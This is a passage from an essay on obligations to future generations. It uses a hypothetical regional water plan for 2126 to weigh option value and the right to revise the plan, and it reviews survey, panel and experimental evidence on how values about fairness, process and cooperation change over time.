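The opposing argument is that having a say is one contested value among others, so it doesn't belong on a list meant to be neutral between them. Strole, in *Rights, Obligations and Future Generations*, distinguishes the basic goods that anyone needs from goods that a particular society values and guarantees, such as a lawyer for people on trial. He argues that the living owe goods of the second kind only to the generations immediately after them. A vote on water seems closer to a lawyer than to food. Studies of fair process also support the opposing argument, since the procedures people prefer vary between cultures.

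Some residents might also see a power to change the formula as a threat. If upstream households outnumber downstream ones, they could vote to take the minority's water, so a downstream farmer would have good reason to want a rule that nobody can change. Rawls later redescribed primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, and people who reject that ideal of citizenship have less reason to accept his list.

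These objections are persuasive against putting a vote on the list but weaker against a power of correction. The farmer might want the formula to be very hard to change, but if the designers had underestimated how much water her crops need, she too would want some remedy. The only loss from having such a power and never needing it is the effort of maintaining it, whereas people who need it and lack it could lose a great deal.

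### A worked example

The size of that difference determines whether the power is worth having. Suppose the government must choose between a fixed formula and an identical formula that residents can vote to replace. It expects the people of 2126 to be either contented, with no interest in who allocates the water, or objectors, who want to decide for themselves. It scores each result out of 100 by how good it would be for them. For contented residents, the formula scores 100. For objectors, it scores 40, and a system of their own choosing scores 80. Keeping the choice open lowers the score by 5 points for either group, because it requires spending on staff and elections.

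| | Contented residents | Objectors | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Formula that residents can replace | 95 | 75 | 85 |

If the odds are equal, the power to replace the formula is worth 20 points before deductions, which is half of the possible 40-point improvement. Economists call this an option value. Claude Henry defined it as the amount a person would pay to be able to decide with all the information available, as Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) explain in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*. Here the government should be willing to give up as many as 20 points for the power, and it has to give up only 5.

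More generally, if *p* is the probability that the residents will be objectors, the replaceable formula is better by

40*p* − 5

points, which is positive whenever *p* is more than one in eight. The government therefore doesn't need to predict that the residents will object. It needs only to think that the chance is greater than 12.5%, and today's survey could be a very poor guide to 2126 and still justify that much. With a cost of 30 points instead of 5, though, the fixed formula would be better at equal odds. The scores also assume that frustrating the objectors is a real loss to them, which is part of the moral claim about the water plan and cannot come from a forecast.

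It may be impossible to defend even a rough probability. Heal and Millner (2017) argue that uncertainty about climate change and biodiversity loss may be too deep for standard expected-value calculations, and that better models would let people express a lack of confidence in their information. The values of people in 2126 seem at least as uncertain. A cautious government could compare each option's worst result without assigning probabilities, and 75 is still much better than 40.

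### Conservation under uncertain preferences

Beltratti and colleagues studied a similar problem, which is whether people today should use less of a resource because later people might value it more. In their basic model, a society uses up a fixed stock, such as an oil field. At some unknown date people's preferences change once. The benefit from any given amount of consumption is multiplied by 1 + *α*, with probability *q*, or by 1 − *β*, with probability 1 − *q*. On average it is multiplied by

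Γ = *q*(1 + *α*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *β*)

If a rise of 50% and a fall of 50% are equally likely, for example, Γ is 1. Beltratti and colleagues prove that whenever Γ is 1, the best plan is the same as if preferences were certain never to change. The possibility that later people will care more is therefore a reason to conserve only if people today expect them to care more on average.

This result is consistent with the water example, where equal odds were enough to justify keeping the choice open, because later people would use their freedom differently in the two cases. Beltratti and colleagues attribute their result to their planner's neutrality towards risk about preferences, but the government in the example is neutral too. In their basic model, the change of preferences makes all consumption more or less valuable by the same factor, so learning their preferences gives later people no reason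 to change how they spread the remaining oil over time. In the water example, contented residents and objectors would choose different systems. If both groups did best under the formula and one cared more about water, the power to replace the formula would have no value.

A second version of the model covers assets that people also value intact, such as a forest. In this version, a change in preferences does affect how much people want to keep. But uncertainty about future preferences can justify conserving either more or less than if preferences were certain to stay the same. When there is only a small probability that later people will value the forest more, the best policy is to conserve less.

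These results count against a general rule of saving whatever later people might want, but they do not make option value unimportant. Beltratti and colleagues quote another economist's example of tropical rainforest, whose value people understand much less well than that of timber or farmland. Better research might show the forest to be worth less than people think. The prospect of that research is still a reason to fell less now, because people can fell the forest later but cannot bring it back.

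### The stake that present people have in later values

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what present people need from later generations, whereas the duties discussed so far rest on what later generations need or might want. In his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine living out their normal lives knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do now. Cancer research would seem pointless to them, and perhaps art and scholarship too. He expects a similar loss of interest in a second version, in which nobody dies early but humanity has become infertile. Scheffler concludes that people rely on the existence of later generations more than they realise, and that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

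A woman who has spent her career building a local water council therefore has a stake in whether anyone in 2126 will care about such councils. If the residents let hers lapse because the formula suits them, they may be no worse off, but something she valued and hoped would continue will have ended. Her reason to care about the values of 2126 does not depend on a forecast, although she could use one to judge how worried to be.

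Scheffler's argument also bears on whether people can be motivated to sacrifice for future strangers. The philosopher Norman Care doubted this in 1982, arguing that people do not love these strangers or feel that they share a community or a common fate with them. If Scheffler is right, people's concern for their own projects can supply some of the motive. Partridge's later survey also retells a story from the Soviet famine of 1921, in which starving peasants refused to eat the seed grain stacked beside their village, saying "We do not steal from the future." However, they were saving the grain for the next harvest, which is a much nearer future than 2126.

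The thought experiments are better evidence that people have a stake in the survival of humanity than that they have a stake in the survival of particular values. Many people would be devastated to learn that no one will be left in 2126, but can accept that their great-grandchildren will probably have different politics. People may also have more of a stake in the survival of a general concern than in the survival of their specific conception of it. For example, an Athenian democrat might have minded much less if people stopped choosing officials by lot than if they stopped wanting an equal say at all.

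The stake also doesn't give later people a duty to keep the values they inherit. According to God and the Good Life's *Gregory Kavka "The Futurity Problem"*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that people may discount the desires of those who live at other times if they cannot satisfy those desires, or if those people cannot experience the result. So nobody today is obliged to buy a horse and buggy because a great-grandmother wanted one. By the same reasoning, people in 2126 could disregard their dead predecessors' wish that they continue to want a vote.

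### When the predicted values seem mistaken

A forecast might give good evidence that most residents of 2126 will hold values that people today think are wrong, such as a wish to deny newcomers any say over water. On Golding's view, the government might then owe those residents less, because they might no longer share the present social ideal. On Barry's view, it would still owe them clean water and a fair range of opportunities, because people with bad values have the same basic interests as everyone else. Scheffler's argument would give people today a reason to argue against the change and to teach their children why newcomers should count, but no reason to neglect the reservoir.

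The power to replace the formula is harder to defend here, because the majority could use it to shut the newcomers out. The government could guarantee a minimum supply and an equal vote for every resident, bar any later majority from removing those guarantees, and leave everything else open to change. It would then rely on its own values to decide what to protect.

A rule that protects present values from later voters risks preserving errors. If the Swiss men who voted against women's suffrage in 1959 had been told that most male voters would support it twelve years later, many would probably have thought the later voters mistaken, and such a rule would have preserved their error. A forecast of disagreement is therefore some evidence that people today may be wrong, and its strength depends on why later people will change their minds. If the residents of 2126 oppose newcomers, their view is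 much weaker evidence if it comes from panic over a drought than if it comes after decades of sharing water with the newcomers.

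## How many years ahead present surveys remain informative

The case for letting the residents of 2126 replace the water formula needed only a rough estimate of the chance that they will object. Today's survey can help estimate that chance only if it is still informative a century from now. Researchers know a good deal about how long people keep their views, because they have surveyed some of the same people repeatedly for years. They know much less about the views of people who are too young to answer or not yet born.

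### Two models of how people change

Suppose a woman rates the importance of having a say in water policy at 7 out of 10. A scandal at the water company then raises her rating to 9. Some years later the scandal has faded and nothing else has affected her view. She might still answer 9 or be back at 7.

The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote these two possibilities as equations. In the active updating model, a person's answer is her last answer plus a lasting change:

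*y*(*i*, *t*) = *y*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *v*(*i*, *t*)

Here *y*(*i*, *t*) is the answer that person *i* gives at time *t*, and *v*(*i*, *t*) is the effect of whatever has influenced her since the last interview. Each change becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so the woman stays at 9. In the settled dispositions model, her answer is a fixed baseline, *U*(*i*), plus a passing disturbance:

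*y*(*i*, *t*) = *U*(*i*) + *v*(*i*, *t*)

The scandal now affects only one answer, and then she returns to 7. Both models allow large or small changes from one interview to the next, but they differ in whether those changes last.

If people update actively, the latest survey is the best guide to their future values, but it becomes less useful as new influences accumulate. If people have settled dispositions, an old survey is as useful as a new one while the same people are alive, and the average can change permanently only through cohort replacement.

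Researchers need at least three interviews with each person to tell the models apart. Take someone who answers 5 and then 9. Under active updating, the best prediction of the next answer is 9. Under settled dispositions it is 7, because both answers are equally good evidence of the baseline. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions:

predicted third answer = *α* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer)

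The constant *α* is the same for everyone. *β* measures consistency, and would be 0 if people answered at random. *φ* is the second answer's share of the predictive weight. A *φ* of 0.5 is consistent with settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 are evidence of lasting change in at least some people.

### Evidence from American panels

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects that included race, free speech, government spending and churchgoing. Three panels of American adults took the survey between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. For 75 of the questions, about 40%, the researchers found no evidence of lasting change. Most estimates of *φ* fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

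A question about abortion shows how small that change is. At each of three interviews, 2,259 people said whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion, and 257 of them switched sides between the first interview and the second. If every switch had been a passing disturbance or an error, about half of the 257, or 129, would have kept their new answer at the third interview by chance. Instead, 147 did, and the extra 18 people are less than 1% of the sample. By this measure, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5% did on any question.

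One exception was gay rights, where all six questions showed some lasting change, in years when party leaders were changing sides and the issue was constantly in the news. Support for legalising marijuana also grew, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. On a few subjects, including whether most people can be trusted, only adults under about 30 showed lasting change. Opinion on a little-known water plan might therefore stay settled for years and then shift quickly if the plan became a national controversy.

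The method can also miss shifts in the population's average, which matter to a forecaster. If an event moves everyone the same distance in the same direction, the constant *α* absorbs the shift and *φ* stays at 0.5. Mistakes in answering also look like temporary disturbances, which makes people seem more settled than they are.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested which of the two models better reproduced the whole pattern of answers, rather than only predicting the third answer. They analysed the same 183 questions separately in each panel, which gave 536 data sets (the "more than 500 questions" in their abstract). A settled dispositions model did better in 71% of the data sets and an active updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive.

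For 69 questions, the settled model was better in all three panels. Active updating was better in all three for only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun that someone buys normally stays in the house. Vaisey and Kiley also tried the strictest possible model, in which neither people's baselines nor the population's average moved in four years. It fitted 83% of the data sets acceptably, which suggests that the earlier test had not missed many large shifts in the average. Because the second paper used the same respondents and questions, it mainly confirms that the result does not depend on one statistical method.

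### Longer panels

In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) analysed 428 measures of attitudes and values from six long-running panels in five countries and found strong evidence that people change lastingly as they move through life. The changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, attribute the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. They calculated what share of the systematic variation in people's answers comes from change within individuals. Across 609 questions from seven surveys, such change was common but generally small. Suppose people's ratings of how much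 they value having a say range from 2 to 9, and each person's baseline moves by half a point in ten years. Everyone has changed, but a ten-year-old survey is still a fairly good guide to who cares most.

*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk 2024) used long-running panel surveys in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to estimate how six life events affect people's politics. The events were marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. None had a substantive effect on the 40 measures of political beliefs and preferences studied. So today's respondents will probably not abandon their politics merely because they marry or retire.

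Keskintürk also points out that a low rate of change doesn't tell us its cause. People's views may be stable because their upbringing fixed them, or because people stay in much the same jobs and social circles for most of their lives. The second explanation would make the panels a poorer guide to the water plan, because the plan would change how everyone in the region deals with authority, and views that had seemed settled might then change.

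### How long values last

Most of these panels asked about attitudes rather than values, which are more general and so might be steadier. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a systematic review of Schwartz's values in 25 adult samples, reports moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Over two or three years, the correlation is typically a little above 0.5. Leijen and colleagues found an average of 0.53 between consecutive interviews, held one to three years apart, in their Dutch panel.

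Most of the short-term movement behind the 0.53 correlation was temporary or due to imprecise measurement. If each answer depended only on the person's previous one, as in active updating, and answers stayed about equally spread out, the correlations would multiply. After the panel's six intervals, the correlation would be about 0.53 to the sixth power, or 0.02. The actual correlation over the whole twelve years was 0.44, and only the fall from 0.53 to 0.44 suggests lasting change.

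Values that people consider important are more stable. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports on 2,875 Australians who picked the most and least important values from a series of short lists in 2017 and again in 2019. The correlation between the two surveys averaged 0.55 but was 0.77 around the 80th percentile of importance. For power over resources, it was 0.92 at the 80th percentile and only 0.25 at the 20th. Benevolence and security did not follow this pattern, perhaps because social pressure leads people to act on those values whether or not they rank them highly.

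The value in that study closest to the water example is the kind of universalism concerned with equality and justice. Its correlation was 0.41 at the 20th percentile and 0.74 at the median, with no further rise at the 80th. A pollster who asked people to rank fairness against other goods could therefore judge better whose objection was likely to last. The researchers suggest that important values are stable partly because people act on them often, which strengthens them. If so, concern for having a say might weaken in residents who never had a chance to act on it.

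Surveys of young adults are the least reliable guide to what the same people will value later. In the Dutch panel, the correlation between values measured twelve years apart averaged 0.34 among Millennials and 0.47 among Baby Boomers. The gap was largest for self-direction, where the correlations were 0.27 and 0.57. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed one German panel over 18 years and another over 26, and found that values kept changing until about the age of 40. People came to care more about others, security and tradition, and less about status and success. A survey of 20-year-olds would probably understate how much the same people will care about others at 40.

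### Moral choices that change within days

Some of the temporary change in panels may come from people answering the same hard question differently on different days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like the years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list, dependent children and past drinking. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them.

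The 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent when each patient had several points in their favour than when nearly everything favoured one patient. People who considered more factors or took longer to decide were also less consistent.

Some participants relied more and more on the factor that mattered most to them. This could mean that they were tired or that their views were becoming clearer, and Keswani and colleagues say it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone. The researchers were concerned about whether an AI system trained on people's moral choices would still predict their later choices. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher among the least consistent participants than among the most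 consistent.

People judging the water plan also have to weigh good results against having no say, so some of their survey answers would probably change within a fortnight. These changes distort an average less than a prediction about one person. Suppose 75% of people lean towards objecting and 25% towards accepting, and everyone answers against their own leaning one time in ten. A poll would find that 70% object (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). A second poll the following week would find about the same, though some individuals would have changed their answers.

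### Why one survey cannot separate age from generation

Surveying young and old people once is faster and cheaper than following people for decades, and the old might show what the young will become. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who took an online *TIME* magazine quiz that matched them to a Star Wars character.

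Participants rated how much they resembled 20 short portraits of people with different values. Older participants cared more about security, conformity and tradition. The 20 separate ratings predicted age better than Schwartz's four broadest groups of values, accounting for about 12% of the variation in age compared with 4%. With the other ratings held constant, people who cared more about treating everyone equally tended to be slightly younger. The average participant was 27.5 years old, so the study has far less data on old age than its total number of participants suggests.

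The larger difficulty is separating the effects of age from those of upbringing, since anyone who was 65 in 2020 was born in about 1955. Setionago (2026) points out in *How your personal values change as you age* that people now in their sixties grew up in a different social and economic era. Their values may differ from those of the young for either reason, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

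Suppose a survey in 2020 finds that 80% of 25-year-olds and 60% of 65-year-olds want a say in how a region shares its water. If people lose interest as they age, support in the younger group will fall to 60% by 2060, a new group of 25-year-olds will be at 80%, and the average will hardly change. If the gap comes from upbringing, the younger group will still be at 80% in 2060, and the average will have risen as they replaced their elders. The survey fits both forecasts equally well, and a larger sample would not show which is right.

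Panels can be more informative because they show whether the same people change their values. The Dutch panel provided evidence of both causes, since generations differed and young adults also changed as they aged. Even a panel leaves some doubt, because people age while the world around them changes. If everyone in a panel came to care more about security, the cause could be ageing or a decade of alarming news.

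### When newcomers replace the people surveyed

Suppose no adult ever changes her mind. The adults of a region form three equal groups, aged 20 to 39, 40 to 59 and 60 to 79. Support for a fair procedure for sharing water is 80% in the oldest group, 65% in the middle group and 50% in the youngest, so the average is 65%. Every twenty years the oldest group dies and a group of new adults arrives, and nobody today knows anything about the newcomers' views.

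| Year | Support in the surviving groups | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80%, 65%, 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 2046 | 65%, 50% | 38% | 72% |
| 2066 | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 2086 | None left | 0% | 100% |

If none of the newcomers support the procedure, average support in 2046 is (65 + 50 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 38%. If all of them support it, the average is (65 + 50 + 100) ÷ 3, or about 72%. Each replacement widens the range by about another 33 percentage points.

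The survey is still of some use in 2046, when the procedure keeps its majority if more than 35% of newcomers support it. By 2066 the only survivors among today's adults are evenly split, so which side has a majority depends entirely on people who have not been surveyed. By 2126 two more groups have arrived since the last of today's adults died.

So even if individuals never changed their values, present surveys would support projections for only a few decades, unless something made newcomers' values resemble their elders'. Shared human needs, secure childhoods and persuasive arguments could do this, and a government could try to do it through schooling. The resemblance may still weaken over time. Suppose each new group differs from the one before it by at most 15 percentage points, the gap between neighbouring groups in the example. The average must then lie between 50% and 60% in 2046, a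 much narrower range than before, but it could be anywhere from 20% to 80% by 2086 and from 2% to 98% by 2126.

The average would reach those limits only if every generation moved as far as possible in the same direction. If some moved up and others down, the average would stay much closer to its starting point. A survey of people alive now cannot show which will happen.

Adults do change their minds, but over decades these changes may matter less than younger generations replacing older ones. On most questions in the American panels, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years. At that rate, fewer than 10% would do so in twenty years, whereas a third of all adults are replaced in the example. An issue that became as prominent as gay rights could be an exception.

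### How well people judge change

Forecasters looking beyond the lives of today's respondents have to judge how views will change. Psychologists have tested whether people can predict such changes in themselves. *The End of History Illusion*, a 2013 paper by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, reported on more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personalities, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten.

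The researchers then compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds expected by age 40 with the change that 40-year-olds remembered since age 30. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. One of the studies used Schwartz's values and found the same gap. In another, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play now.

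Critics object that different participants looked back and looked forward, and that people may remember more change than took place. Quoidbach and his co-authors had a partial answer for personality but no similar check for values. They compared their personality results with an American panel that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and the actual change was close to what their own participants remembered.

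Another objection is that predicting no change can be sensible. Suppose a man rates the importance of having a say at 6, and thinks that in ten years he is equally likely to rate it at 4 or at 8. If he is asked to answer as his future self, his best single guess is 6. He would appear to expect no change, even though he is certain his rating will move by two points. The studies are therefore better evidence that people predict answers close to their present ones than that they believe they have stopped changing. Either way, it is doubtful that today's respondents can predict whether they will still object to the water plan in ten years.

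People are not much better at judging how society has already changed. In *Widespread Misperceptions of Long-Term Attitude Change* (2022), Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana asked Americans to estimate how public opinion had moved on 51 issues with decades of polling. Participants were wrong about most of them. They tended to think past opinion was more conservative than it was, and so to overestimate the liberal shift. On gun control, they believed support had grown when it had fallen.

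Such errors matter because people often forecast by extending a trend. If support for having a say in public decisions rose by 10 points over the last forty years but a forecaster believes it rose by 30, she would predict another 30 points over the next forty. The actual trend, if it continued, would add only 10. Polling records can correct this error if pollsters asked the relevant question decades ago.

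Experts with good data have also struggled to predict social change. *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change*, published by the Forecasting Collaborative in 2023, reports the results of two forecasting tournaments. Teams of social scientists received more than three years of monthly data on subjects such as ideological preferences, political polarisation, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias, then predicted each measure month by month for the following year. The first tournament drew 86 teams, who made 359 forecasts. The second began six months later with newer data and drew 120 teams, who made 546 forecasts.

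On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as predicting the historical average, extending the past trend in a straight line or assuming that the latest figure would drift at random. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject, based their forecasts on past data and used simpler models.

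The tournaments covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made prediction unusually hard. But assuming no change should work well over a single year, at least for settled views. In the example with three age groups, one year replaces about a sixtieth of the adults, so the average could fall by at most about 1.3 points or rise by at most about 0.3. Experts therefore had little room to improve on the latest figure as a forecast. They would have much more room over several decades if newcomers differed from their elders, because the latest figure would then be a poor forecast.

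Forecasters may also do better if they predict only which way opinion will move. Strimling and his co-authors did clearly better than chance at this in their forecast of American opinion, but they were predicting only the next survey results. Pollsters began to survey representative samples only in the 1930s, so nobody can yet compare public opinion surveys taken a hundred years apart.

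## Whether views about fairness and process have changed over recent decades

Forecasters have no single long record of how much people care about fair process. Researchers have observed how people divide money, counted how often strangers cooperate, and asked the public who should make decisions. Most of this work covers a few decades at most, and only the questions about who should make decisions are directly about process.

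### Games of division

In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money, say $10, and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, so a first player who expected this would offer no more. The dictator game removes the second player's right to refuse, so a first player who gives money away in that game cannot be doing it for fear of rejection.

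Few people play either game purely selfishly. In a 2004 meta-analysis of ultimatum games, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen found that proposers offered about 40% on average and that responders rejected about one offer in six. In a 2011 review of dictator games, Christoph Engel found that the average gift was about 28%. Proposers in the ultimatum game are therefore probably generous partly because they fear rejection.

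Most of these players were students in rich countries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues took the games to 15 small-scale societies, where average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in all 15 societies departed substantially from selfish behaviour. The differences between societies depended on how far people traded in markets and how much they gained from working together, not on individual players' characteristics.

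A player who gives little may not care much about fairness, or he may think he deserves more than half. Almås and colleagues keep these explanations apart with a simple model. If a player keeps *y* out of a total of *X*, and dividing the money wastes none of it, his satisfaction is

*y* − *β*(*y* − *m*)² / 2*X*

where *m* is the amount he considers his fair share and *β* is the weight he gives to fairness. He does best by keeping *m* + *X*/*β*, or everything if that comes to more than *X*.

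Suppose two dictators each have $100. One thinks $50 is his fair share and has a *β* of 4, so he keeps $75. The other thinks $65 is his fair share and has a *β* of 10, so he also keeps $75, even though he cares much more about fairness. In the terms used for the water plan, *β* measures the strength of the general concern, and *m*, the share a person considers fair, expresses a specific conception of it. If people gave away less in 2020 than in 1980, either *β* or *m* could have changed.

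A well-designed experiment can separately measure how much weight people place on fairness (*β*) and what they think is fair. When two players have earned the same amount, most accounts of fairness imply an equal split, so whatever a dictator keeps beyond half reflects a low *β*. When an outsider with no money at stake, called an impartial spectator, divides other people's earnings, his choice reflects only what he thinks is fair.

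In a Norwegian study of 15-year-olds, family background was related to what the teenagers considered fair but not to how much they cared about fairness. As dictators, dividing money that they and a partner had earned equally, they gave away less than half, though closer to half than to nothing. Teenagers from poor and less educated families were no more or less selfish than the rest. As spectators, dividing money between two workers, the poorer teenagers were more likely to split it equally when one worker had produced more.

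### Luck, merit and a fair share

Researchers usually distinguish three views of when an inequality is fair. Suppose one worker makes 30 baskets that sell for $2 each and another makes 10 that sell for $4 each. Neither controls the prices, and together they earn $100.

| View | Inequalities it accepts | First worker gets | Second worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | None | $50 | $50 |
| Meritocratic | Those due to performance | $75 | $25 |
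| Libertarian | Those due to performance or luck | $60 | $40 |

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of these views, reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in September 2026. Each participant acted as a spectator for two real workers on an online platform, one of whom had received a $6 bonus and the other nothing. The spectator could leave the money as it was, move some of it or split it equally, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*.

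Some spectators learned that a lottery had chosen the winner, and others that the more productive worker had won. A third group learned that a lottery had chosen the winner but that half of any money they moved would be lost.

The researchers measured the inequality that spectators left with a Gini index, which for two people is the difference between their incomes divided by the total. A split of $6 and nothing scores 1, $4.50 and $1.50 scores 0.5, and $3 each scores 0. The average was 0.366 when the winner was lucky and 0.678 when the winner was more productive, an increase of 85%. Making redistribution costly raised the average only from 0.366 to 0.417, an increase of 14%. People all over the world seem to care much more about where an inequality came from than about the cost of removing it.

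People disagree about whether someone should keep what they gained by luck. When spectators divided money between a lottery's winner and loser, the average inequality score was 0.366. Since no split can score above 1, at least 36.6% of spectators let the winner keep more than the loser. Almås and colleagues found that the meritocratic view is most common in the West, but that the egalitarian and libertarian views also have substantial support in many countries. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most participants in China and India opposed redistributing what someone had gained by chance.

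Rich countries with similar institutions also differ. In an earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, merit raised the Gini index by about 20 percentage points among Americans and 15 among Norwegians, while the cost of redistribution made hardly any difference in either country. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway had many more egalitarians.

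The games are about results, but the lottery version also raises a question about process, because the lottery was impartial and gave both workers the same chance. Spectators who let the result stand may have thought that a fair procedure makes any outcome fair, while those who evened out the money evidently disagreed. The designers of the water plan would be relying on the first view if they defended the formula solely as impartial. Nobody asked the spectators whether the workers should have had a say in how the bonus was awarded.

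People's attitudes to inequality can also change even if their idea of fairness stays the same. People around the world generally believe that luck matters more than merit in shaping life outcomes, according to the Norwegian School of Economics summary *A Global Glimpse into How People Think About Inequality* (2025). Someone who thinks rewards should depend on merit will probably want more redistribution if she comes to believe this. A pollster who asked her only about taxes might conclude that her values had changed.

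### Differences between places and change over time

The 60-country study shows that people alive at the same time, with the same human nature, can hold very different conceptions of fairness. This is good evidence that these conceptions depend on how and where people live, and could therefore change. The study does not show whether any country's conception has changed, or how fast one might change.

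A poor country such as India will not necessarily become more meritocratic as it grows richer. Across the 60 countries, the share of meritocrats has a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of national income per person, but Almås and colleagues point out that the cause could run in either direction. People may learn to value merit from institutions that reward it, or people who value merit may build such institutions, which then make the country rich. Religion or some other old cultural difference could also explain both. In the World Values Survey, many Asian countries became much richer without the change in values that a comparison of rich and poor countries would have suggested.

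There is better evidence of change within individual lives. Most Norwegian children in the fifth grade were egalitarian, but from the seventh grade onwards most were meritocratic. Each grade contained different children, but a generational difference is unlikely to explain the change over a gap of only two years. Among adults, one experiment found that people who had been unemployed were less willing to let others keep what they had earned. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, people with more exposure to war favoured more equal shares within their own group, but not for outsiders. People in 2126 who have lived through a drought or a war over water may disagree with people today about what a fair share is, but still care just as much about getting one.

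No one appears to have repeated the same division game with comparable people over several decades. *Fairness preferences revisited*, which comes fairly close, gave Americans online the simple division games that Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel had used with German students in a 2004 study. Like the Germans, the Americans cared about the total paid out. But selfishness explained more of their choices than it had in Germany, and concern for the worst-off person did not explain them. The replication succeeded on up to 80% of comparisons, depending on the standard used.

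The country, setting and kind of participant changed along with the date, so the differences are weak evidence of change over time. The same study followed some of its participants through the pandemic and found no meaningful change in their preferences.

Repeated measures of views about procedure are nearly as scarce. The global study of moral norms by Strimling and his co-authors probably comes closest, with survey questions on protest, equal rights for immigrants and convicting the innocent. Opinions on these issues changed slowly, and not all in the same direction.

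### Cooperation between strangers

Psychologists do have records of a related behaviour, cooperation between strangers, going back to the 1950s. They study it using social dilemmas, in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. For example, four people might each receive $10 and choose how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. A player who puts in $10 gets only $5 of it back, while each of the others gains $5. But if everyone puts in all their money, each ends up with $20, compared with the $10 they would keep if nobody contributed.

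*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, combined 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants. Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* reports that the cooperation rate among young adults rose from 0.38 to 0.46 over the period, or a little over one percentage point per decade, after the researchers controlled for other differences between the studies.

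The result surprised the researchers, because many Americans think their society has become less trusting and less committed to the common good. Liu, Spadaro and colleagues (2026) have since studied that belief directly in *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China*. The belief, like the misjudged trends in public opinion that Mastroianni and Dana documented, is a reason to distrust forecasts based on people's impressions of the past.

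Cooperation also rose in China. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, analysed 254 studies from 1999 to 2019 with 29,249 participants, whose average age was between 18 and 28. They found that the increase was larger than in the United States and happened over a much shorter period.

The trend is real but small compared with the differences between experiments. The year of the study explained only about 1% of the variation in Chinese cooperation rates. In a model that also included the features of each game, letting players talk to one another raised cooperation as much as about 35 years of the trend, and letting them reward or punish one another raised it as much as about 18 years. The rules of the game therefore affected cooperation much more than the year of the study did. In Tyler's Chicago survey, situations also mattered more than personal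 characteristics.

The causes of the increase are unclear. In China, cooperation was correlated with national income, city living, higher education and internet use, but also with the share of people who were divorced or living alone. All of these rose during the same two decades, and almost anything else that rose steadily would have shown a similar correlation. Paul Van Lange, who worked on both meta-analyses, suggests that people in cities may gradually learn to cooperate with strangers as they once did only with friends and acquaintances.

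Cooperation is only an indirect measure of concern for fairness. A player might contribute out of generosity, or because he expects the others to contribute and wants to do his part. If people came to expect more cooperation from strangers, cooperation could increase without any change in what they value. A player who cares a lot about fairness might contribute nothing because he thinks the others will take advantage of him. The students who took part in 1956 may also have differed in background from those in 2017, since far more young people now go to university.

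The record is still evidence against the idea that concern for other people has collapsed in either country. It cannot show whether people's conception of fairness has changed, because a contribution of $10 looks the same whether the player believes in equal shares or in repaying favours. It also cannot show what people prefer about process, because the experimenter set the rules and the researchers counted contributions rather than asking who should set the rules.

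### Whether younger generations value democracy less

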